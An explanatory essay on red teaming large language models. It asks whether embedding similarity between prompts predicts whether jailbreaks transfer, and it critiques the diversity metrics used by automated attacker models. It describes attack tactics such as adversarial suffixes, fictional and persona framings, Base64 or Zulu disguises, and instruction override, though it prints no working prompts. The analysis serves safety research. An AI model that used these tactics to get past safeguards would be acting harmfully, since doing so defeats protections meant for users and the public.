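# Does semantic similarity between prompts predict whether attacks transfer?

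## The assumption and the three kinds of transfer

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the attack is usually a prompt, the text a user sends. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should prevent. Most jailbreaks can be separated into a request, which the model should refuse, and an attack, which is whatever the attacker does to the request so that the model complies. The attack might be a fictional framing, a translation into a rare language, or an adversarial suffix, which is a string that an automated search finds and the attacker adds to the end of the request. These suffixes usually look like gibberish.

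Automated red teaming produces more prompts than anyone can read, so the people running it want to know which prompts expose the same weakness. The simple way to sort them is to count prompts that mean nearly the same thing as one finding. Whether that is reasonable depends on transfer, which is whether an attack that worked in one place also works in another.

### Judges and attack success rates

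To say whether an attack transfers, we first have to define success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function J(R; P), which takes the model's response R and the original request P and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge scores 1.

The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases (a response containing none of them counts as a success), a classifier that flags harmful text, or another language model with written instructions. These judges disagree a good deal. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges over the same 520 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One author, labeling by hand, counted 5.0%. The judge with the lowest rate mostly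 missed fake news and fake reviews, while the one with the highest flagged many refusals as successes, including many refusals to help with bombs or other weapons.

Errors like these cluster by topic, which is a problem for any study of similarity. If a judge misses every successful fake-news attack, it will record any two fake-news prompts as failures, and its mistake will make them seem to behave alike.

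Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on the number of tries. A request that gets through on 1% of attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98, of getting through at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that allowed one attack 392 tries and its rival only one. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) sample ten responses to each prompt, score each response from 0 to 1, and call the mean score the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. A prompt that draws nine refusals and one full answer has strength 0.1 and success 1.

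### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that a model assigns to a text so that texts can be compared by distance. Developers train embedding models so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of "similar directions" is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

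The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose prompt A has the vector (3, 4), prompt B has (4, 3) and prompt C has (4, −3). Each vector has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25. For A and B, the numerator is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so the cosine similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. For A and C, the numerator is 3×4 − 4×3 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the vectors are perpendicular. Length doesn't affect cosine similarity, so a fourth prompt at (6, 8) would have a similarity of exactly 1 with A, even though its vector is twice as long.

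*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) defines the semantic similarity of two prompts as this number. The paper computes it twice, once from the attacked model's activations and once with a separate sentence-embedding model, and the two results can differ. Both are proxies for similarity of meaning. The scores are also hard to interpret on their own, because embeddings tend to point in similar directions (anisotropy), which gives even unrelated texts a high score.

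### Three kinds of transfer

In a harmless example, a library runs a chatbot that its developer has trained never to reveal how a novel ends, and a user finds a framing that makes it reveal one novel's ending.

- **Transfer across requests:** the same framing also gets the chatbot to reveal the ending of a different novel.
- **Transfer across wordings:** someone paraphrases the framing, keeping its meaning, and it still gets the ending of the first novel.
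- **Transfer across models:** the original prompt, word for word, gets the ending out of another library's chatbot, which runs on a different model.

These kinds of transfer need not occur together. For example, a framing that relies on the plot of one novel might still work however it is paraphrased but fail for every other book.

Real attacks can also transfer across requests without reliably transferring across models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, searched for suffixes using 25 requests. On models whose safety training consisted only of supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), the successful suffixes mostly worked on new requests too, including hate-speech requests unlike anything in the original 25. Transfer across models was inconsistent. Suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chatbots, on average did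 not raise the success rate on three models that had gone through preference training, where a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

Wording can be just as brittle. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, had ChatGPT paraphrase the whole prompt, suffix included, before the target model saw it. Success on Vicuna-7B fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack at all. This is a harsh test, since the paraphraser mostly just dropped the gibberish, and one could object that a paraphrase without the attack is no paraphrase of the attack. But that is rather the point about suffixes: they have no meaning for a paraphrase to preserve. (On a third model, Alpaca-7B, paraphrasing barely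 changed anything, because that model complied with 95% of the harmful requests anyway.)

Some attacks work on only one model. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can be tricked into authorizing payments they should not, replayed every attack against 14 models. At its Levels 2 to 4, ten single-message attacks succeeded, each against exactly one model. Attacks spread over several messages transferred somewhat better. Of the 73 that succeeded, 40 worked on two or more models, and none worked on more than five.

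Attack transfer is older than chatbots. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that tiny changes to an image that fool one classifier can fool others too. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) examined transfer between different kinds of machine-learning model, and *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single change could fool a classifier on most images, much as one attack can work across many requests. The landmark paper for language models is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Its suffixes, found on open models, also worked on new requests and on commercial chatbots, though success rates ranged from about 2% on Claude 2 to about 87% on GPT-3.5.

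### The assumption, stated exactly

Suppose prompt p has succeeded against a model, and q is some other prompt. The assumption is that if q lies close to p in embedding space, p's success raises the probability that q succeeds as well, *beyond what the strength of the attack and the weakness of the model already imply*. As a formula, for prompts q that one compares with a successful p:

log-odds that q succeeds = strength of q's attack + weakness of the model on q's request + β × similarity(p, q)

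(Log-odds, explained below, are a way of writing a probability.) The assumption is that β is greater than zero. Merging findings based on this assumption also requires β to be large.

The clause about strength and weakness matters most. Suppose one framing succeeds on 90% of requests and another on 10%, and within each framing success is random and independent from one request to the next. If the two are pooled in equal numbers, half of all prompts succeed. But if one prompt succeeds, a second prompt with the same framing succeeds 82% of the time (both succeed in 0.5×0.81 + 0.5×0.01 = 0.41 of cases, and 0.41/0.5 = 0.82). Prompts with the same framing share much of their text, so they will tend to lie close together in embedding space. Similarity will then look like an excellent predictor of success, even though the prompts have no connection beyond their framing.

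Similarity may still predict transfer, but the framing's success rate gives the same prediction without any embeddings, and that prediction doesn't show that two prompts exploit the same weakness. A weak enough model also makes attacks appear to share a weakness. At Level 5 of *APort Vault*, where the prompt instructs the agent to comply, 13 attacks beat 13 of the 14 models. *APort Vault* attributes this result to the instruction rather than the attacks.

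There are at least two ways to remove the effects of strong attacks and easy requests. Ball and colleagues fit a regression on 990,000 combinations per model, each consisting of the request a suffix was made for, the suffix, and a different request on which they tried it. Besides similarity, the regression includes a fitted term for each suffix and each target request, which accounts for strong suffixes and easy requests. This tests something close to the assumption but not identical to it, since a suffix made for p sometimes fails on p and works elsewhere. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, take 1,212 prompts, each of which puts one of 300 requests into one of 91 attack templates. They estimate how strong each template is and how hard each request is for a given model, then subtract both. What remains is specific to the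 pairing of template and request. Their question is about models rather than embeddings, but if the assumption holds, the evidence would have to appear in that remainder.

Two claims that sound like the assumption are much weaker. The first is that similar prompts share a topic. This is usually true, more or less by design, but it implies nothing about whether the prompts succeed. The second is that similar topics have similar average success rates. Suppose 60% of prompts about one topic succeed and 10% of prompts about another do. Knowing a prompt's topic then helps predict whether it will succeed, but also knowing whether its nearest neighbor succeeded may not improve the prediction. A prompt on the first topic could have a 60% chance of success either way.

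Topic averages can also differ because some of the requests aren't actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study in which some categories had success rates of 80% to 94% with no attack. One of the adult-content requests was for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can give without violating any sensible reading of a provider's policy. A high success rate in that category reflects the choice of requests and reveals little about the model.

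The assumption does not apply to transfer across models, at least when the same prompt is sent to both. The prompt's similarity to itself is always 1, so similarity cannot predict whether the attack transfers. Predicting this kind of transfer requires other information, such as the models' responses or their internal activations (including the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts).

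### How to read the statistics

Studies of transfer report their results in several different currencies.

**Log-odds coefficients.** The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% chance is odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A coefficient of 0.5 means that the log-odds go up by 0.5 when the predictor goes up by one unit, often one standard deviation. The odds are then multiplied by e^0.5, or about 1.65, which is called the odds ratio. The change in probability depends on the starting probability. A 10% chance becomes about 15%, and a 50% chance about 62%. With 990,000 observations, even a trivial coefficient can be statistically significant, so its size is more informative than its significance.

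**Variance explained**, or R², is the share of the variation in outcomes that a statistical model accounts for, from 0 to 1. Regressions like that of Ball and colleagues have two R² values. The marginal R² includes only the predictors of interest, here similarity, and the conditional R² also includes the terms for individual suffixes and requests. If the marginal R² were 0.01 and the conditional R² were 0.60, similarity would account for 1% of the variation, and differences between individual suffixes and requests would account for another 59%.

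**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. If two successful attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three failed ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Angell and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another. They count a jailbreak as successful if the best of ten responses scores at least 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on how common success is, so when successes are rare, a score with a fairly high AUROC can still rank mostly failures at the top.

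**Rank correlation** replaces each value with its place in the order and measures how well two orders agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). If four prompts have similarities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 to some successful prompt, and success rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 80%, the rank correlation is 1. Ordinary correlation, which measures closeness to a straight line, is about 0.82 for the same numbers. You can't tell from either figure that three of the four prompts almost never work.

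## How red-teaming tools use embedding distance

Automated red-teaming tools use embeddings mostly to avoid finding the same attack repeatedly. They usually measure the distance between two prompts as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. They use this distance to reward an attacking model for novelty, score the diversity of a set of attacks, remove near-duplicates, and label attacks by strategy.

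Removing near-duplicates relies on the assumption from the previous section, that nearby prompts tend to succeed or fail together. Rewarding or scoring diversity relies on something more like the converse, that distant prompts exploit different weaknesses. Neither assumption implies the other. In the library example, one framing might reveal the endings of both a romance and a war novel. The two prompts could be far apart because the novels are different, yet exploit the same weakness.

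### A reward for novelty

One way to automate red teaming is to train a language model, the attacker, by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes prompts, a judge scores the target's responses, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. Attackers of this kind tend to find something that works and then repeat it. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by paying the attacker for novelty. Their attacker learns to maximize the average value of

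R(y) − β D(π, π_ref) − λ_E log π(x | z) + λ_S B_SelfBLEU(x) + λ_C B_cos(x)

- R(y) is the judge's score for the target's response y to the prompt x. Here the judge is a classifier that estimates the probability that y is toxic.
- D(π, π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the attacker π has moved from the model it started as, π_ref. Subtracting it discourages gibberish.
- log π(x | z) is the log-probability that the attacker assigned to x, given its own instructions z. Subtracting it rewards unlikely prompts, which keeps the attacker's output somewhat random.
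- B_SelfBLEU(x) is minus the overlap in words and short phrases between x and the attacker's earlier prompts.
- B_cos(x) is minus the summed cosine similarity between x and those earlier prompts.

The β and λ terms are weights. Only the last term uses embeddings. Writing φ(x) for the embedding of x and X for the set of earlier prompts, it is

B_cos(x) = − Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)), summed over every x′ in X

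(The paper prints the vector lengths in the denominator as squares, which makes no difference if every embedding has length 1.)

Because this formula sums the similarities to all earlier prompts, it rewards distance from the bulk of them, which isn't quite the same as being new. Take the vectors from the previous section and suppose the attacker has already written A, at (3, 4), and C, at (4, −3). If it now copies A exactly, the similarities are 1 and 0, and the reward is −1. If it writes B, at (4, 3), the similarities are 0.96 and 0.28, and the reward is −1.24. The exact copy gets a higher reward than the new prompt. B gets the higher reward only once the history contains more than seven copies of A.

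Hong and colleagues' attacker found more prompts that drew toxic responses than plain reinforcement learning did against two open instruction-following models, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B. Its prompts were also more varied across most toxicity thresholds. But they measured variety by word overlap and embedding distance, which they had also rewarded in training, so some of the gain in variety follows from the training objective. The two measures also aren't independent, since rewarding low word overlap alone raised embedding diversity too.

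The classifier that judges toxicity can also be wrong. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the attacker found 196 prompts whose responses the classifier counted as toxic. In one published example, the classifier gave a 94% probability of toxicity to a response explaining that a language model can't realistically become a doctor. In another, it gave 51% to a claim that college football isn't a real activity. It's hard to call either response toxic. An attacker rewarded for novelty can find many different prompts whose responses are misclassified this way, and the diversity score will count them all.

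A novelty reward uncovers new weaknesses only if a new kind of attack is the easiest way to get far from old prompts, but there is often an easier way. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that their attacker could raise its diversity just by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized length.

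### Similarity as an anchor

Beutel and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, also use similarity in the opposite way, as something to reward. They first collect a large number of goals for the attacker, each with an example attack. The examples are varied but mostly don't work. The attacker then learns to write working attacks, and part of its reward depends on the cosine similarity s between its attack and the example:

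anchor reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.75)))

A similarity of 0.65 gives a reward of about 0.27, and 0.85 gives about 0.73. A midpoint as high as 0.75 makes sense if even unrelated texts score well above zero, a problem called anisotropy. Each goal has its own example, so an attacker that stays near the examples can't collapse onto a single prompt. This works if the examples differ in ways that matter and the attacker preserves those differences. In a comparison with one training run per setting, anchoring to the examples increased diversity much more than rewarding the attacker for achieving the specific goal.

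The anchor keeps the topics apart, but the attacker still used the same tactic on quite different goals. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it make several attempts at each goal and rewarded it for differing in style from its own earlier attempts. To isolate style, they found the directions in embedding space that the goals occupy and removed those directions from each attack's embedding. Suppose the first of three entries encodes the goal, and two attacks have embeddings (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is 16/25 = 0.64. Without the first entry they are (3, 0) and (0, 3), with a similarity of 0, so they count as completely different in style. The reward is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt, so an exact copy always gets the minimum.

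The subtraction assumes that topic and tactic occupy separate directions. That seems doubtful when, for example, an attack disguises a request as a question about history, because the change of topic is the tactic.

The table shows how attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 performed against GPT-4 Turbo. The diversity columns give average distances, and results in each row that involves training are averaged over three runs.

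| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Goal-specific reward and anchor | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, plus reward for differing from earlier attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with that reward restricted to style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

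By this measure, the novelty reward quadrupled diversity compared with rewarding success alone. But Beutel and colleagues read the attacks and found them "fairly uniform to the human eye". The success rates in the table also come from a general content filter. When a response had to meet the attack's specific goal to count as a success, the attacker in the fourth row succeeded 15% of the time and those in the last two rows only 3%. The last two had higher diversity scores but mostly ignored the goals that were supposed to make their attacks diverse.

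### Scoring a finished set of attacks

Other researchers use embedding distance to compare what tools have already produced. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that plans attacks over several messages. Each plan specifies a persona, a context and an approach. For each harmful request, the researchers embedded ten random plans and compared them in pairs. The average diversity score was 0.702, against 0.278 for ActorAttack, an earlier system.

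However, the two scores come from different kinds of text. For ActorAttack, Rahman and colleagues embedded short pairs of an actor and a relationship, and a difference in format can change the average distance regardless of how varied the attacks are. Comparing the messages the two systems actually sent is fairer, and the gap is then much smaller (0.466 against 0.288).

Even a fair comparison would count weaknesses only if different plans exploited different weaknesses. For one request, the plans had an average score of 0.82 and included a technology journalist, a psychologist, a drama teacher and an ethical hacker. Their descriptions have little in common, but all four have a respectable professional reason for asking, and a model that accepts one such reason may well accept the others.

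Against a version of Llama-3-8B with extra safety training, the success rate rose from 70.7% with 10 plans to 97.6% with 40. It's unclear how much of the gain came from diversity, because 40 plans also meant four times as many tries, and Rahman and colleagues did not run 40 near-identical plans for comparison.

PersonaTeaming, which rewrites prompts in the voice of a persona, comes with a measure that takes success into account. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, define the "attack embedding" of a successful prompt as

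φ(successful prompt) − φ(nearest unsuccessful prompt)

If two prompts are almost the same and only one works, the difference between them should isolate what made that one work. The diversity score is the average straight-line distance between attack embeddings.

This requires the nearest failure to differ from the success mainly in whatever made the attack work. It might instead differ in topic, or it might have succeeded on another try. The published averages suggest that the nearest failures often aren't very near. The baseline method scored 0.92 against GPT-4o. If the attack embeddings are about equally long and roughly perpendicular to one another, like random directions in a high-dimensional space, each is about 0.65 long. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine similarity between a success and its nearest failure would then be only about 0.79.

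Straight-line distance also does not distinguish the size of a change from its kind. The attack embeddings (0, 0.2) and (0, 1.2) point in the same direction and are 1.0 apart, while (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are perpendicular and 0.71 apart. A tool whose successful attacks lie far from any failed attack can therefore score as diverse even if the same change explains every success.

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) extends the experiment to six target models, and in one result the attacks seem to score high on diversity without being varied. The persona with the highest success rate was a revisionist historian (25.7%, against 15.3% for the baseline), which the researchers attribute to its moving requests into earlier eras. The diversity score based on word overlap fell from 0.592 to 0.580, while the average distance between attack embeddings rose from 0.923 to 0.937. The differences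 are small, but by embedding distance, at least, a persona that relied heavily on one tactic didn't look any less diverse.

### Attack Diversity Retention

A more careful version of the diversity score compares an attacker with an earlier version of itself. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker (Qwen2.5-14B) and a defender (Phi-4-mini) against each other in three separate runs of 12 rounds each. In each round, the attacker was updated twice and the defender once. For each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 requests and received a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with no reward for variety. The defender then learned to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers it had given.

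After every attacker update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks on each of 26 other requests. Tava tried these on the original defender, so that a change in the success rate could only come from the attacker. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) after u updates is

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0), with both sums over the requests b

where d_b(u) is the average cosine distance between all pairs of attacks on request b. (Eight attacks make 28 pairs.) The measure includes failed attacks, but leaves out those that are too short or too long, or in which the attacker itself refuses. A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. Because it compares only attacks on the same request, an attacker can't raise its score by changing the topic from one request to the next.

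| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR, final check | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR after matching for length, final check | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Success of the first attack on each request, before and after training | 4%, 85% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 77% |
| Average attack length after the last update, relative to the start | 1.89 | 1.16 | 2.07 |
| Leading strategy's share of successful attacks at the last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

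Each run lost 37% to 39% of its spread while its attacks became far more successful. Before declining, ADR rose to 1.41 in Run 1 and 1.66 in Run 2. Over all of training, ADR and success had rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.91, but ADR was about as strongly correlated with the number of updates, so these figures can't show that success caused the narrowing. Tava decided to stop training after seeing ADR fall clearly below 0.75 in all three runs, which probably makes the final results look somewhat more certain than they are.

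Part of the decline comes from attack length. Even before training, the shortest third of pairs had an average distance of 0.239 to 0.261, compared with 0.196 to 0.208 for the longest third. Since attacks grew longer during training, ADR would have fallen somewhat even if they had stayed as varied. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the loss shrank to between 28% and 32%. The 95% confidence intervals all stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75, the threshold for counting diversity as reduced. This correction is probably incomplete, because the longest group has no upper limit and nearly all the later pairs in Runs 1 and 3 fell into it.

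Length can also have the opposite effect, as with the padding that Beutel and colleagues had to penalize. The direction presumably depends on whether the extra text is arbitrary or similar across attacks. Either way, comparing two attackers' diversity without checking their prompt lengths is risky.

### Strategy labels and near-duplicates

The last row of the table comes from automatic labels. Tava wrote short descriptions of seven strategies, such as hypothetical framing, role play and claims of authority, and labeled each successful attack with the strategy whose description had the closest embedding. This method works if an attack's strategy, rather than its topic or length, determines which description is closest. Other tools, such as Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, build categories into the search itself.

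By these labels, the three runs ended with very different mixes of strategies. In Run 1, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successful attacks, and no other strategy made up more than 9%. In Run 3 it made up 32%, followed by contextual manipulation at 30%, format transformation at 19% and instruction override at 17%. Two successful attacks drawn at random would share a label about 63% of the time in Run 1 and 26% in Run 3. Yet ADR after the same update was 0.64 in Run 1 and 0.62 in Run 3, so someone who saw only ADR would conclude that the attackers had narrowed to about the same degree.

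Differences in what the two measures cover could explain the mismatch. ADR covers all valid attacks on the 26 test requests, while the shares cover only successful attacks on the 96 training requests. ADR is also calculated within each request, while the shares pool all requests. An attacker that used one strategy per request but changed it between requests would have a low ADR and an even mix of labels.

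More importantly, the labels come from the same embedding model as ADR, and no human checked them, so they aren't independent evidence of which strategies the attackers used. An attack was supposed to be labeled "Other" if its similarity to every description was below 0.25, but none of the 6,157 successes that Tava pooled from early and late in training were, so the cutoff can't be used to judge whether the labels fit. The comparison does show that one embedding model can give nearly equal spreads and very different strategy mixes, so the spread isn't a reliable measure of the mix.

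Tava used a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.95 to identify near-duplicates. Their share rose from at most 4.5% before training to between 13% and 21% at the end. Tava only counted the near-duplicates, but a tool that deletes them will work properly only if prompts above the cutoff behave alike. Deng and colleagues based their attack embedding on the possibility that prompts can be close together and still have different outcomes. If a tool keeps one prompt from each cluster without checking which ones worked, it may keep a failure and discard a success. The cutoff also misses some repetition, since paraphrases of one template can easily fall below 0.95.

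### Why use embedding distance at all?

Red-teaming tools use embedding distance partly because it takes little computation. Comparing 1,000 prompts takes 1,000 embeddings and 499,500 pairwise similarities, which an ordinary computer can calculate quickly. Trying each of 1,000 attacks on 100 requests takes 100,000 responses from the target, and a judge has to score them all. Embedding distance requires no queries to the target, so it's also useful when the target is slow or expensive, or when its provider blocks accounts that send too many attacks.

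Embedding distance also catches literal repetition, which is a real problem. The attacker that Beutel and colleagues rewarded only for success had a diversity of 0.02, and in the examples that Hong and colleagues published, plain reinforcement learning repeatedly produced almost the same question. We can tell that such a set of attacks is too narrow without a theory of weaknesses, so a very low diversity score is more informative than a high one.

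None of these papers tests whether distant prompts exploit different weaknesses. One could test this by training a model to resist one attack and then checking whether distant attacks still work more often than nearby ones. Rahman and colleagues came close when they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on a safety dataset built with ActorAttack. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 21.4% to 8.8%, while X-Teaming's fell only from 79.2% to 77.4%, so the two systems seem to exploit at least partly different weaknesses. But this compares one system with another, and nobody checked whether the X-Teaming attacks that still worked were the ones furthest from the training data.

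## What embedding similarity measures, and how anisotropy distorts it

Embedding distance can separate one weakness from another only if the embedding model places prompts according to something related to how the prompts work as attacks. Red-teaming tools mostly use sentence encoders for this, which turn a whole sentence or prompt into one vector. A sentence encoder usually starts as a language model and is then trained contrastively to give texts that belong together closer embeddings than texts that don't.

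### How an encoder learns to place texts

Each step of contrastive training uses an anchor text q, a positive p⁺ that should end up near it, and some negatives p⁻ that should end up further away. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, use a common version of the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. For one anchor it is

loss = −log [ e^cos(q, p⁺) / (e^cos(q, p⁺) + Σ e^cos(q, p⁻)) ]

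where the sum runs over the negatives. Suppose there is only one negative. If the anchor's cosine similarity is 0.9 with the positive and 0.8 with the negative, the fraction is 0.52 and the loss is 0.64. Pushing the negative away until its similarity is 0.1 raises the fraction to 0.69 and cuts the loss to 0.37.

What the encoder learns depends a lot on the negatives. In the standard version, these are the positives of other, randomly chosen anchors, so most are about a different topic. If the anchor asks how a novel ends and the positive asks what happens in its last chapter, the negatives might be a soup recipe and a football report. Topic and vocabulary are enough to pick out the positive, so training does little to make the encoder represent finer differences, such as whether the writer wants the ending revealed or kept secret. The loss also doesn't depend on how any other model responds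 to the texts, so two prompts that both get a chatbot to misbehave will end up close together only if they resemble each other in some way that positives resemble their anchors.

The usual test of sentence encoders, which compares cosine similarities with human ratings, also emphasizes topic. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) rescales these ratings to run from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two texts are on different topics, 0.2 that they share only a topic, and 1 that they are equivalent. Cao objects that this scale is mainly about topic and leaves out negation.

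### What harmful requests cluster by

In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) embedded harmful requests about cyberattacks with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence encoder. They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to form 14 clusters. This matched the number of categories, such as malware and phishing, that six language models had assigned to the requests by vote. The clusters largely followed topic. One contained almost every keylogging request, another 83% of the phishing requests, and a third 73% of the social engineering requests.

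These figures overstate how well the clusters match the categories. The table of results covers 114,912 records, but nearly all of them come from 125 requests, each repeated once for all 912 attack strategies. Hossain and colleagues cite password cracking and privilege escalation as categories that fall into a single cluster. But each of these two has exactly 912 records, presumably copies of one request, and identical texts always land in the same cluster. Malware makes up 57% of the records and appears in 13 of the 14 clusters. Guessing each record's category from the most common one in its cluster would be right 71% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing malware.

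The categories also follow topic more than intent. For password cracking, privilege escalation, remote code execution and USB attacks, the published example of a "harmful" request is a question about how to defend against the attack, though the researchers may have softened these examples for publication. There is good reason for a model to answer such a request and refuse one for the attack itself, even though the two share a subject and most of their vocabulary.

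Conversely, two prompts can make the same request and have almost no similarity. Hossain and colleagues also compared requests with versions disguised by existing attacks, this time using the larger encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. The average similarity to the originals was 0.10 to 0.12 for versions in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and 0.14 to 0.20 for versions in Zulu. These scores are only slightly higher than the average of about 0.02 for unrelated English texts with this encoder.

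### Negation and reversed intent

"Tell me how this novel ends" and "Don't tell me how this novel ends" call for opposite behavior from the library's chatbot. Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, automatically negated the first sentence of each pair, and used ten encoders to check whether the original sentence was closer to its negation or to its partner. Among pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was closer 52% of the time. Even among pairs rated above 0.8, which are close to paraphrases, the partner was closer only 77% of the time. For example, the encoder bge-base-en-v1.5 gave the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.88 with a near-paraphrase and 0.96 with its own negation.

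Truong and colleagues give an example without the word "not" in which all-mpnet-base-v2 rates "Global warming is real" as slightly more similar to a sentence calling global warming a hoax (0.81) than to one saying there is no doubt that it's real (0.78).

Encoders do represent negation, but it has little influence on cosine similarity. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) finds that in models that embed images and text in the same space, adding "not" to a concept moves the text's embedding in a fairly consistent direction. The shifts for different concepts have an average cosine similarity of 0.62. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that in models that embed audio and text in the same space, negating a sound moves the embedding much less than replacing it with a different sound.

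Further training can make an encoder more sensitive to negation, but it can also worsen the encoder's performance on other tasks. Truong and colleagues trained all-mpnet-base-v2 further on 248,000 examples in which the negative was a negated version of the anchor. The similarity between the global warming sentence and the hoax sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39. On NevIR, which tests retrieval with negated queries, the encoder's score rose from 8% to 41%, where guessing gets 25%. But its average score for ordinary retrieval fell from 43.1 to 35.8, and its clustering score fell from 43.7 to 36.9.

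All of these tests used ordinary sentences rather than harmful prompts. Intent can also reverse without negation, as when "prevent" replaces "cause". Given the results for "not", encoders probably underweight such changes too.

### Anisotropy and the shared component

Anisotropy is the tendency of embeddings to point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure it as the mean cosine similarity between randomly chosen pairs of embeddings. This mean is 0 if the embeddings are spread evenly in all directions, and it gets closer to 1 as they become more anisotropic.

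Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy for individual words inside three early language models. In GPT-2, two random words had an average similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 through 8, and almost 1 in the last layer. A raw similarity means little without this baseline. If random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than random words are on average. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the baseline from every score.

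A simple model shows how this happens. Write each embedding as

x = m + z

where m is a part that all texts share and z is the part individual to each text. Let m have squared length 9 and each z have squared length 1, with every z perpendicular to m. Each embedding then has squared length 9 + 1 = 10. If two texts are unrelated, their individual parts are perpendicular to each other too, and

cos(x₁, x₂) = (9 + 0)/10 = 0.90

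If the texts are closely related and their individual parts have an inner product of 0.8, the similarity is (9 + 0.8)/10 = 0.98. Without the shared part, the similarity would be 0 for unrelated texts and 0.8 for these related ones. In general, if the individual parts have a similarity of s, the measured similarity is (9 + s)/10.

This makes fixed thresholds unreliable. Tava's cutoff for near-duplicates was 0.95, which under these assumptions would catch any pair whose individual parts have a similarity of at least 0.5. The anchor reward of Beutel and colleagues, with its midpoint at 0.75, would give an attacker 0.82 out of 1 for an unrelated text. Diversity scores also fall, because every distance shrinks to a tenth of what it would be without m. A set of unrelated attacks would have an average distance of 0.10 instead of 1.

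The ranking stays the same because (9 + s)/10 always rises with s, so nearest neighbors, AUROC and rank correlation don't change. A regression coefficient for a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity doesn't change either, because the shared part shifts and rescales all the scores in the same way.

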